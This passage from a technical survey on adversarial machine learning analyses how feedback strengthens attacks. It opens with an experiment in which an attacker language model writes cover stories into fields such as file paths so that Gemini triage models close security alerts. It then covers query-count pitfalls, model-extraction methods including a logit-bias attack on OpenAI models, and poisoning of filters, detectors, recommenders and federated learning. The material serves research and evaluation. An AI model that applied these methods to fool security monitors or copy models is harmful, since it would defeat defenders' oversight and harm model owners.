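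A second language model played the attacker. It wrote text into fields that a real intruder could fill in, such as a program's file path or the justification for using a privilege. It then received only the verdict, and could revise the text and try again. An attempt succeeded if the triage model closed the case. The intruder controlled such a field in 46 attack cases.

Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, the weaker of the two triage models, closed 19 of the 46 cases before the attacker wrote anything, leaving 27 to attack. Gemini 4 triaged only 28 of the cases and closed 4 without an attack, leaving 24.

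| Attempts | Flash-lite | Flash-lite with stricter rule | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | – | 17% |
| 4 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| 8 | 56% | 30% | not tested |

Under the stricter rule, the model could close an alert only if confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9. Under this rule, Gemini 4 closed 8% of its attacked cases within four attempts. Most of the texts that worked were cover stories that made the activity sound like routine maintenance.

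The first attempt used no feedback, so the 22% success rate measures how well the attacker model guesses. Feedback explains at most the rise from 22% to 56%, and some of that rise may come from repetition alone. In a related test, Canale found that about 10% of verdicts flipped for reasons unrelated to the inserted text. The sample is also small, with 15 successes in 27 cases and a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 72%.

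An intruder inside a company network would also rarely learn the verdict so reliably, and the attempts were conspicuous. Against flash-lite, 85% of them led the model to call the case malicious. Closing one alert may not hide the attack. When Canale tested a complete detection system with Gemini 4, the attacker got the model to close the alert in two of seven attacks, but each of these two had also set off another alert that the attacker could not influence. Still, the experiment shows that a few tries can more than double an attacker's success, and that a test with a single attempt per case would have missed this.

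### How query counts mislead

Many papers summarize an attack by its success rate and its median or average number of queries. If the query figure covers only successful runs, a better attack can look worse. For example, two attacks might be tested on the same ten images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on five images, after 100, 120, 150, 200 and 250 queries. Attack B needs the same number of queries on each of those five and also succeeds on four harder images, after 800, 1,200, 2,000 and 4,000. The median over successes is 150 for A and 250 for B, although B did at least as well on every image. If each failure counts as more than 10,000 queries, B's median becomes 525 and A's rises above 5,000.

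Andriushchenko and colleagues plot the average number of queries over successful attacks only. Leaving out failed attacks matters little when nearly every attack succeeds, but it matters much more in Lowd and Meek's spam experiment, where the medians left out more than a quarter of the runs against one filter.

The choice of test cases can distort the query count even when the count includes every failure. When Suya and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of the images with its first query, which only added random stripes and used no feedback. Such images lower the average for every attack and are of little use for measuring how well an attack uses feedback. Good algorithms are easier to tell from weak ones when the attacks are targeted, the permitted changes are smaller, or the models are trained to resist attacks. When Suya and colleagues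 halved the permitted change in one test of attacks developed on surrogate models, the success rates of some attacks that had worked almost every time fell below 60%.

The results of label-only attacks also depend on the starting input. If the attacker knew only that the toy filter accepts (0, 5), the first bisection would end at (0.8, 4.4), a distance of 4 from the intended order. Starting from (1, 3), it ended at a distance of 2.53. If a researcher gives a new attack good starting points and an old one poor ones, the difference in results will reflect the starting points as much as the algorithms.

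Fixed query limits cause a related problem, since the best attack for 500 queries may not be the best for 10,000. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with an attack based on Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of all earlier answers to choose the next query. The Bayesian attack was better at low query counts, but it needs so much computation that RayS was far ahead when both had the same running time on the attacker's machine. The Bayesian attack is therefore the more relevant test for a company that charges by the query or bans accounts quickly, while RayS is more relevant when attackers can query a model freely on their own hardware.

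Limits on the attacker's own computation can be just as arbitrary. Researchers who compute targeted attacks on surrogate models have often stopped after 40 rounds of optimization. When Suya and colleagues let the attacks run longer, the success rate of one rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. The longer run still took less time than 40 rounds of a competing attack.

The most serious distortion Suya and colleagues found came from unequal access to surrogate models. An earlier paper had presented ODS-RGF, an attack that could use four surrogates, and compared it with Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way: they first tried adversarial examples generated on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images for which those examples had failed.

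| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after surrogates | yes | 100% | 117 |

In the original comparison, ODS-RGF seemed to need about half as many queries as the older attack, but it needed more than ten times as many when both had equal access. The idea of trying surrogates first had been published before ODS-RGF, so the stronger comparison was already possible. An assessor who relied on the published figures would have overestimated how many queries an attacker needs by a factor of ten.

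### Plotting success against queries

A curve avoids several of these problems. For each number of queries q, it shows the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal within the budget:

S(q) = cases in which the attacker succeeded within q queries / all cases attempted

Failed runs stay in the denominator, so the curve levels off below 100% if the attack cannot solve the remaining cases. The success rate at the first query shows how much the attacker achieved without feedback. Readers can look up the success rate for any query budget they consider realistic and see where one attack overtakes another.

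For Canale's experiment, with the cases that the models closed by themselves included at zero attempts, the curve has these points:

| Attempts | Flash-lite, 46 cases | Gemini 4, 28 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 14% |
| 1 | 54% | 29% |
| 4 | 63% | 29% |
| 8 | 74% | not tested |

The owner wants the 74%, which is the share of these attacks that would escape the analysts if the intruder had eight tries. The 56% in the earlier table is more useful to a researcher because it measures how often the attacker overcame a model that was right at first. Either figure alone could mislead a reader who wanted the other, so a report needs to give the number of cases closed without an attack.

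Evaluators should also describe the test beside the curve: what the attacker saw after each query, which surrogates and starting inputs were available, how large a change was allowed, and how long the attack ran on the attacker's own machines. If the owner punishes suspicious requests, a second curve should count only the flagged queries. Both curves should stop where the testing stopped. Gemini 4's results held steady between the first and fourth attempts, but flash-lite closed five more cases between the fourth and eighth. Only a longer test could show whether Gemini 4 would have done the same.

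## Measuring how much of a model can be copied through its answers

A copied model can be good in one respect and poor in another. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish copies that do the target's job well (task accuracy), copies that give the same answers as the target (fidelity), and copies that match it on every possible input (functional equivalence).

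A copy's accuracy is how often it gives the correct answer, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target. Suppose the target is a fraud filter that is right about 90 of 100 test orders. A copy that gets all 100 right has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 90%, because it disagrees with the filter about the ten orders the filter got wrong. A copy that matches the filter on every order, including the ten mistakes, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. Someone who wants to stop paying for the service would prefer the more accurate copy, but someone planning to evade the filter would prefer the one that repeats its mistakes, because they hope to exploit them.

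An attacker can't recover a model's exact parameters from its answers, because different parameters can produce the same answers. For example, many neural networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behavior unchanged. The attacker can therefore at best find parameters that are functionally equivalent to the originals.

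Testing a copy on a sample of inputs can't prove that it is equivalent to the original. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks with only 12 hidden units that return 0 for all but one in 4.3 billion inputs, if each input feature has 256 possible values. A copy that always returned 0 would pass any ordinary test. Deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with the weights of both. Researchers therefore report how often the copy and the original agree on some set of inputs and, where they have the true weights, how close the recovered weights are to them.

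### Training a copy on the answers

The simplest method is to send the target many inputs and train a surrogate on its answers. The attacker needs suitable inputs but need not know how the target is built. Knockoff Nets, a well-known attack of this type, uses the target's probabilities to train an accurate surrogate.

Jagielski and colleagues tried the approach on an image classifier with 193 million parameters, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker trained a surrogate on the public ImageNet photographs, using the target's probabilities as labels. For comparison, the researchers trained the same surrogate on ImageNet's own labels, without querying the target. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the surrogate's top five.

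| Source of labels | Images labelled | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | about 130,000 | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| Target | about 130,000 | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet | about 1.3 million | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| Target | about 1.3 million | 94.3% | 96.2% |

The attacker's copy reached a fidelity of 96.2%, but a surrogate trained without querying the target reached 95.1%. Two competent models for the same task agree most of the time anyway, so a fidelity figure means little unless it is compared with that of a model the attacker could have trained alone. This attacker could have used public labels, but one with only unlabelled photographs would have gained much more from the target.

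Attackers can also need fewer queries if they train on inputs that the target never labelled. In semi-supervised learning, the surrogate learns from a few labelled examples and from its own predictions for the rest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a semi-supervised surrogate reached 88.0% accuracy after 250 queries, while ordinary training reached 86.5% after 4,000. The target's accuracy was 95.75%. But the attacker had all of the target's training images, without the labels, and few companies in the survey by Grosse and colleagues had publicly accessible training data.

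An attacker who trains a copy on the target's answers has trouble reaching very high fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the exact training data and settings of a model that classifies pictures of clothes. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to fool the target, and 60.2% of random noise images. Training starts from random numbers and processes the data in random order, so two runs produce different models. Fixing all these random choices raised agreement on the test pictures only to 93.7%, because the graphics processors' arithmetic was not perfectly repeatable.

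In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) cite 93.4% as the maximum for a copy in this experiment. Jagielski and colleagues' copies of a model that reads house numbers reached 97.6%, so 93.4% isn't a general limit. The drop on altered pictures matters more to an attacker preparing an evasion, because the surrogate has to predict the target's behaviour on those pictures.

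### Choosing the next query

In active learning, the attacker chooses queries whose answers the current surrogate cannot predict. When the model has a single input, the attacker can do this by repeatedly halving an interval. For example, if a filter starts blocking orders at an unknown amount between $0 and $1,000, ten queries narrow the threshold to a $1 range, while randomly chosen amounts would take about 2,000 queries.

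With more input variables, the boundary is a surface, and finding one point on it no longer determines where the rest lies. The attacker trains a surrogate on the answers so far, queries the target on inputs where the surrogate is least certain, and trains the surrogate again. Chandrasekaran and colleagues formalized the connection between this procedure and model extraction, and Oliynyk and colleagues list several later attacks that use the procedure to make fewer queries.

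The semi-supervised attack uses fewer queries without choosing them based on earlier answers. Jagielski and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, but point out that the non-adaptive version evades detectors that look for suspicious query patterns.

Some attackers have no suitable inputs. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes "data-free" attacks, in which the attacker generates artificial inputs and uses the target's outputs, instead of knowledge of the training data, to improve the next batch.

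### Solving for the parameters

An attacker who knows the form of a simple model can calculate its parameters instead of training a surrogate. The toy filter computes s = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and reports the confidence c = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Reversing that formula gives s = ln(c / (1 − c)), so each reported confidence yields an equation with three unknowns. Three queries are enough:

| Order (x1, x2) | Reported confidence | Score s |
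|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00247 | −6 |
| (1, 0) | 0.01799 | −4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00669 | −5 |

The score at (0, 0) is the offset, b = −6. Raising x1 by one adds 2 to the score, so w1 = 2, and raising x2 by one adds 1, so w2 = 1. The attacker now has the filter's exact parameters, apart from small errors if the filter rounds its confidence. A shop may not accept an order for $0, but any three orders that don't lie on a line would work.

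Copying a linear classifier with n inputs takes n + 1 queries if it reports its confidence in each answer. Lowd and Meek's attack, which saw only the spam filter's labels, used a median of 261,000 queries to disguise one spam message with a dictionary of 23,000 words. If the filter had reported its confidence, 23,001 queries would have revealed the weight of every word.

With labels alone, the attacker of the toy filter has to search for the boundary. Halving the interval between (0, 0) and (5, 0) ten times gives a point very close to (3, 0), and doing the same between (0, 0) and (0, 10) gives a point very close to (0, 6). The line through these two points is 2x1 + x2 = 6, so about 20 queries give a copy that makes practically the same decisions. But x1 + 0.5x2 = 3 and 20x1 + 10x2 = 60 describe the same line. For the blocked order (4, 2), the confidence is 0.982 with 2x1 + x2 = 6, 0.881 with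 x1 + 0.5x2 = 3, and almost exactly 1 with 20x1 + 10x2 = 60. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) state in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. The copy can therefore have perfect fidelity in its labels and still report the wrong confidence.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, brought such attacks to wide attention in 2016. According to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), it showed that simple query strategies could recover logistic regression models (such as the toy filter), decision trees and neural networks with high fidelity. For decision trees, Tramèr and colleagues traced the paths that lead to different answers, which Jagielski and colleagues count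 as functionally equivalent extraction. Tramèr and colleagues copied neural networks by training a copy on the target's answers, because a network's parameters combine in ways that a few linear equations cannot separate.

### Recovering the weights of a neural network

Later attacks exploit the way ReLU units switch on and off. If an attacker changes an input to a ReLU network steadily, the output follows a straight line until a unit switches and the line bends. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 4) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. At the bend, the slope of the output changes by 6 in the direction of x1 and by 3 in the direction of x2. From this, the attacker can infer that the unit weights x1 twice as heavily as x2, and can then use the position of the bend to work out the offset on the same scale.

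The bend in the output does not show which side of it the unit is active on. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), a unit that switches on at a given point and one that switches off there bend the output equally. They differ only by the linear term z, which other units could supply. Cryptographers call finding the active side "sign recovery".

Jagielski and colleagues used these bends to recover networks with one hidden layer:

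1. Follow a line through the space of inputs and look for bends. Where a stretch has only one, extend its two straight parts and calculate where they meet, which avoids a long series of halvings.
2. At each bend, measure how the slope changes for every input. This gives the unit's weights up to a common factor.
3. Try inputs that affect one unit and no other, and see on which side the output reacts.
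4. Solve linear equations for the second layer.

For networks that classify handwritten digits, the attack recovered 12,500 parameters with about 150,000 queries and 100,000 parameters with 1.2 million, or about 12 queries per parameter. The smaller copy agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images, and the larger one disagreed on two. Recovering the 12,500 parameters took about as many queries as training the surrogate of the 193-million-parameter classifier on a tenth of the ImageNet photographs. A larger target therefore requires more queries when the attacker recovers its weights, but not necessarily when the attacker trains a copy.

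This precision depends on strong assumptions. The attacker sees the network's raw outputs to 64-bit precision, can submit any numbers as inputs, and attacks a hidden layer with fewer units than the network has inputs. Deeper networks are harder because bends from several layers appear together and small errors in one layer grow in the next. Finding the active side of each unit by trial and error would also take up to 2^256 attempts for a layer of 256 units. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes a polynomial-time method that later researchers found for this step, which also used raw outputs.

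An attacker who sees only labels cannot see the output bend, but can look for bends in the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces and usually changes direction where a unit switches on or off. The attacker can follow the boundary until it turns, and combine many such points to work out the unit's weights. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first label-only attack meant to achieve functional equivalence, which recovered a network of 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. But the networks in these tests had at most four hidden units, according to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. Almost all the parameters must therefore have been weights on the inputs, so the parameter count made the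 task look harder than it was.

Carlini and colleagues found a label-only method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of units. To find a unit's active side, they walk along the boundary in both directions and measure how far they get before a unit in a later layer switches. The distance is usually shorter on the active side, so they repeat the test at many points and take a majority vote.

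They applied the method to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden units in four layers. Recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and finding the active sides took about 8.5 hours more. These times come from separate tests of the steps, not from a complete attack. The researchers assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly and calculated some directions from the network's own formulas. They also did not sort the boundary points by unit, which would have taken weeks in its simplest form. According to Ito and colleagues, a later version of the paper added a complete attack through queries, but on a small network whose weights the researchers had constructed rather than trained.

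The method also may not always run in polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single unit that is almost always active can stop the attack, and that finding inputs that make it switch becomes exponentially harder with depth. The paper proposed recovering such units from their effects on later layers.

In 2026, they carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. Their method finds the active sides from boundary points that the attacker has already collected, without further queries. The targets classified digits or clothes and had layers of only 16 units. The attack recovered every unit except those that were active on at most 1% of random inputs. The results show how steeply the cost rises:

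| Target | Feedback | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 12,500 parameters | raw outputs | 150,000 | 100% of test images |
| Four hidden layers, 13,500 parameters | labels | 5.3 billion | 98.5% and 100% of random inputs |
| Six hidden layers, 14,100 parameters | labels | 106 billion | 99.9% and 99.7% of random inputs |

Two extra layers increased the number of parameters by about 4% but multiplied the queries by 20, because the researchers collected 20 times as many boundary points. At one query per second, 5.3 billion queries would take 168 years. The agreement figures were measured on random noise. The units that the attack missed may be active more often on real pictures, so an owner needs to know which inputs were used to measure a figure such as "98% agreement".

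### One layer of a production language model

These attacks do not carry over to large language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain that language models take words as input rather than numbers an attacker can adjust, are far larger, return less precise outputs, and contain components that the ReLU attacks cannot handle. They instead recovered the last layer by working backwards from the output.

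A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it condenses the text so far into h numbers, and its last layer multiplies these by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can't vary independently, because h is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the Llama models, for example, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

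For example, if a model has three tokens, h = 1 and W = (2, 1, −1), one prompt might produce the scores (4, 2, −2) and another (6, 3, −3). Since one answer is a multiple of the other, the attacker learns that h is 1 and that W is some multiple of (2, 1, −1). For a real model, the attacker collects the scores for more than h prompts and counts how many are linearly independent to find h. The same calculation gives W up to an unknown h × h matrix. As with the scale of the toy filter, the attacker cannot resolve this ambiguity from answers alone.

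OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely. Subtracting the bias gave the four scores relative to that token. They repeated this across the vocabulary with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed the sizes they found.

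| Model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Recovering ada's layer took up to 20 million queries but cost $4, so an attack's budget can look large when counted in queries and small when counted in dollars. The recovered weights were off by about 0.0005 on average, compared with about 0.02 for random weights.

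After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers' suggestions included removing the bias option and refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. OpenAI had already withdrawn a similar combination in 2023 that let users see log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompt. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because an attacker who can still set a bias can adjust it until the model's choice of token changes. This takes 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

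Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack below the last layer, because the rest of the model is nonlinear. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer, though it reveals the model's width, which often correlates with its total size.

### Copying what a language model does

An attacker can copy a language model's behaviour using only its text output. *JudgeStealer* (2026) calls this "functionality extraction" and distinguishes it from "component extraction", which targets weights or design. In one of its examples, Model Leeching, the attacker writes a prompt template for a single task, collects ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, and trains the much smaller RoBERTa-Large on them. The copy has different weights, and the attacker learns nothing about the target's layers. Good performance on the chosen task also doesn't guarantee good performance on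 others.

Copies of language models are harder to measure than copies of classifiers because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Fidelity therefore depends on how the evaluator judges similarity. Jagielski and colleagues' general definition leaves that choice open, although they compared only labels. Query budgets and access have also differed between studies. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that runs six extraction attacks on models that return only text. It keeps the query data and budget the same within each comparison and measures the copies' capability as well as their fidelity.

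Progress in copying behaviour has not brought attackers close to recovering a large model's weights. The largest network in Ito and colleagues' complete label-only attack had about 14,100 parameters, while the smallest Llama model that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested has about 500,000 times as many. But a company can lose much of a model's commercial value if others copy only its behaviour, and the 2026 disputes over distillation are about this kind of copying.

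In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), Liu and Moitra proved that an attacker can learn any "low-rank" language model in polynomial time by choosing the beginning of a text and observing how the model continues it. In such a model, a limited set of numbers summarizes everything about the beginning that affects the continuation. Hidden Markov models, an early type of language model, are low-rank, but the theorem does not establish that today's commercial models are. The attacker learns to reproduce the model's probabilities for text, but not necessarily its weights, because different weights can produce the same probabilities.

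## Measuring poisoning when the attacker can see its effect

Evasion and extraction do not change the target model, so the attacker learns more about the same model from every response. In poisoning, feedback can guide the attack only if the attacker can observe how the model changes and then plant more data.

Attackers can see the effect of poisoning more easily in some systems than in others. A spam filter may retrain once a week, and an attacker can see the effects only in the mailboxes it protects. An anomaly detector, which learns what is normal and raises an alarm at anything else, may update after every data point. A seller who poisons an online shop's recommendations can check whether the shop now recommends their product more often. In federated learning, many devices or companies train a shared model, and the participants in each round receive its latest version.

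An attacker who cannot observe the model has to plan the poison in advance, using general knowledge or a surrogate model. Such attacks can do severe damage, so measuring the benefit of feedback requires comparing attacks that use it with attacks that don't.

### A spam filter ruined without feedback

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes with a larger version of Stern, Mason and Shepherd's method. They put an entire dictionary into the spam the filter trained on, so that almost any word could count against a legitimate message.

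SpamBayes first gives each word w the score

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain w. Suppose there are 5,000 of each, and a word appears in 2 spams and 20 legitimate messages. Its score is 0.09. After 101 dictionary messages, the score is 0.83. A word ten times as common also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.37, so the attack does most harm to rare words.

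In the experiment, 101 attack messages among about 10,000 made the filter so inaccurate that it would have been useless to most users. A list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups worked better than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. The attacker controlled 1% of the messages but a far larger share of the text. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

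Nelson and colleagues also tried to block particular messages, as a company might to stop a rival's bid from arriving. They attacked a filter trained on 5,000 messages by sending it 300 spams containing words they expected in the target message. Guessing 30% of a target's words was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

None of these attacks used feedback. A company that wanted to block a rival's bid would not normally learn whether the bid had arrived. But if an organisation trains one filter on everyone's mail, as Nelson and colleagues assumed, an accomplice with a mailbox there could test the filter after each retraining. The attacker could then send more messages if the first batch failed, or stop before anyone noticed.

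### Dragging a running mean

The advantage of following the model is easiest to calculate for a simple anomaly detector. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that keeps the mean c of past data points and accepts any new point within a distance r of it. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request outside this radius. They can send new data but cannot alter data the detector already has.

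The attacker sends harmless points that lie just inside the edge of the accepted region, on the side of the malicious request. Each point pulls the mean slightly towards that request, and the accepted region moves with it. The attacker then places the next point at the new edge.

If the detector has n past points and keeps them all, the first planted point moves the mean by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i points, the total shift is

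r · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r · ln(1 + i/n)

Each step is smaller than the last because the planted point joins a larger collection. If the detector instead keeps a fixed window of n points and each new point replaces an average one, every step has the same length, r/n. The total shift is then r · i/n. For n = 1,000, the attacker needs this many points:

| Shift of the mean | All history kept | Fixed window |
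|---|---|---|
| 0.18 r | 197 | 180 |
| 1 r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 r | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Keeping all past data makes it very hard for an attacker to shift the detector far, but it hardly helps against small shifts. It also makes the detector slow to adapt when legitimate traffic changes.

An attacker who cannot follow the mean and keeps sending points at the original edge shifts it by only r · i/(n + i) if all history is kept. After 1,718 points the shift is 0.63 r, and it never reaches r however many points the attacker sends, whereas an attacker who follows the mean can move it any distance. Someone who supplied all the data and knew n and r could calculate the mean's position without observing it, but in practice other people's data moves it too. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker always knows the current mean, since anyone who can intercept the application's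 traffic can train on roughly the same data.

They also tested a rule under which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour, which should keep the stored data diverse. The attack still progressed steadily, and in simulations with many input variables it progressed faster than it did against the fixed window above.

An experiment with real data used web requests recorded at a research institute and 20 types of exploit. The detector had 250 training points and used the nearest-neighbour rule. The attacker had to replace at most 35% of those points to get an exploit accepted. The exploits were close to normal traffic to begin with, lying only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region in a related test.

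These figures assume that the attacker supplies all new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, legitimate points keep pulling the mean back towards its old position. With a fixed window, the attacker's average push per point is νr/n, while the pull back is (1 − ν)D/n when the mean has moved a distance D. The two balance at

D = r · ν/(1 − ν)

so the mean will on average never move further than that. The formula assumes that the detector goes on accepting all legitimate points. If some fall outside the moved region, the pull back weakens, so Kloft and Laskov suggest halting updates when false alarms rise.

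For n = 1,000 and the most distant exploit, which needs a shift of 0.179 r, their formulas give:

| Attacker's share of new data | Furthest average shift | New points until the exploit gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 r | never |
| 14% | 0.16 r | never |
| 16% | 0.19 r | about 3,340 |
| 20% | 0.25 r | about 1,570 |
| 50% | 1 r | about 390 |
| 100% | no limit | 179 |

When Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack with this exploit, it failed when the attacker sent 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, close to the calculated threshold of 15.2%. Across all 20 exploits, the thresholds ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Sending 15% of a popular website's traffic would be expensive, but a single computer might be enough on a quiet site.

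Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied poisoning of a network monitor that uses principal component analysis to learn the main patterns of variation in normal traffic. The monitor raises an alarm when traffic departs from those patterns. An attacker can add harmless extra traffic along the route of a planned attack, so that the monitor learns to treat variation there as normal. A sudden increase might set off an alarm, but the attacker can raise the volume a little before each retraining. The increases can follow a fixed schedule, though an attacker who sees the alarms could adjust the increases to stay just below the threshold.

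The number of planted points an attacker needs can also be used to compare detectors. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* derives estimates of the minimum for three other common methods and checks the estimates against the number needed on standard test data.

### Planning several steps ahead

In the running-mean attack, taking the largest possible step each time is also the best plan overall. That changes if larger alterations cost the attacker more. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered an attacker who intercepts training examples one at a time and can alter each before the model learns from it. The attacker knows how the model updates and sees its current parameters, but does not know which examples will come next. The cost of each step is

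cost = λ · (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) + (how much the attacker altered the example)

where λ sets the importance of the goal. This makes poisoning a control problem, like keeping a vehicle on course with as little fuel as possible. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate from past examples what future ones will look like.
2. Plan the alterations that minimize the total cost over the next h examples.
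3. Make only the first alteration, see how the model changes, and plan again.

In one test, the model had to find the centres of two groups of numbers, which were at −1 and +1. It started with estimates of −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them to −3 and +3. Later penalties counted slightly less than earlier ones.

| Attacker | Total cost over 500 examples |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
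| Minimizes only the next cost | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead and replans | 1,265 |
| Knows all examples in advance | 1,256 |

The short-sighted attacker also saw the model after every example, but did little better than no attack at all. The attacker who planned ahead made large alterations early and then needed only small ones to hold the model in place. An attacker with complete foreknowledge needs no feedback, so the small gap between the last two rows shows how well feedback and planning can make up for not knowing the future.

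Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in ten tests with real data. The planning attacker matched the one with complete foreknowledge in all seven tests where it looked 80 examples ahead. In the other three, it looked only 20 ahead to save computing time and did worse.

This attacker sees every example and every set of parameters, which few outsiders could do. The cost formula also leaves out detection. A defender who watched for unusually large changes might catch the attacker in the early phase, so the plan with the lowest cost under this formula may not be the safest for the attacker.

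### Recommenders that report their own poisoning

Outsiders have better access to recommender systems, because anyone with an account can add data and see recommendations. Attackers usually try to promote a product by creating fake users whose clicks or ratings connect it with popular products.

Attackers can plan a poisoning attack without feedback. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) treats the choice of fake ratings as an optimization problem and solves it approximately. The attack got the chosen products recommended to substantially more users, even when the attacker did not know the recommender's architecture and saw only part of its data.

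PoisonRec, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns from the recommender's responses. According to *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of such attacks, it uses reinforcement learning. The program injects fake activity, receives a reward based on the effect, and adjusts its next injection to earn a higher reward. It needs no knowledge of the model. CopyAttack, from 2021, gets its reward through "spy users", accounts the attacker uses to check whether the planted data has changed the recommendations.

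The weakness of this approach is that it needs many trials. *Towards Robust Recommendation* lists low data efficiency and unstable learning among the approach's problems. If a shop retrains its recommender every night, 1,000 trials would take almost three years, and the fake users from earlier trials would still be in the data unless the shop removed them. Some attackers therefore practise on a simulator. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) describes a reinforcement-learning attack trained this way, and names long training times and restricted access as obstacles to working on real systems. Feedback is easier to get from a simulator, but the attack must then transfer to the real system, as it must with any other surrogate.

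### Federated learning under laboratory and production conditions

Federated learning seems to give a poisoner ideal feedback. In each round, a server sends the current model to clients such as phones. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, and the server adds the average update to the model. An attacker who controls some clients can compare successive versions of the model and tailor the next update to the latest one.

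The strongest attacks use this access to get past servers that filter out suspicious updates. In Fang and colleagues' attack, the attacker estimates the honest average from the clients it controls, chooses a direction opposed to it, and scales the malicious update to pass the filter. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack also adapts the direction to the data and searches for the largest update that still passes. The studies that established these attacks and the defences against them typically used 50 to 100 clients, all taking part in every round, and the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of them.

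Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that such conditions do not occur in production. The team, which included two Google researchers, pointed to Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of its clients would require 250 million phones. They considered 0.01% a realistic upper limit for an attacker who breaks into devices and manipulates updates directly (model poisoning), and 0.1% for one who only changes the data on the devices (data poisoning). For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their price of $25 each.

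They tested both kinds of attack on a server that simply averages all updates, with these results for accuracy:

| Data set | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |

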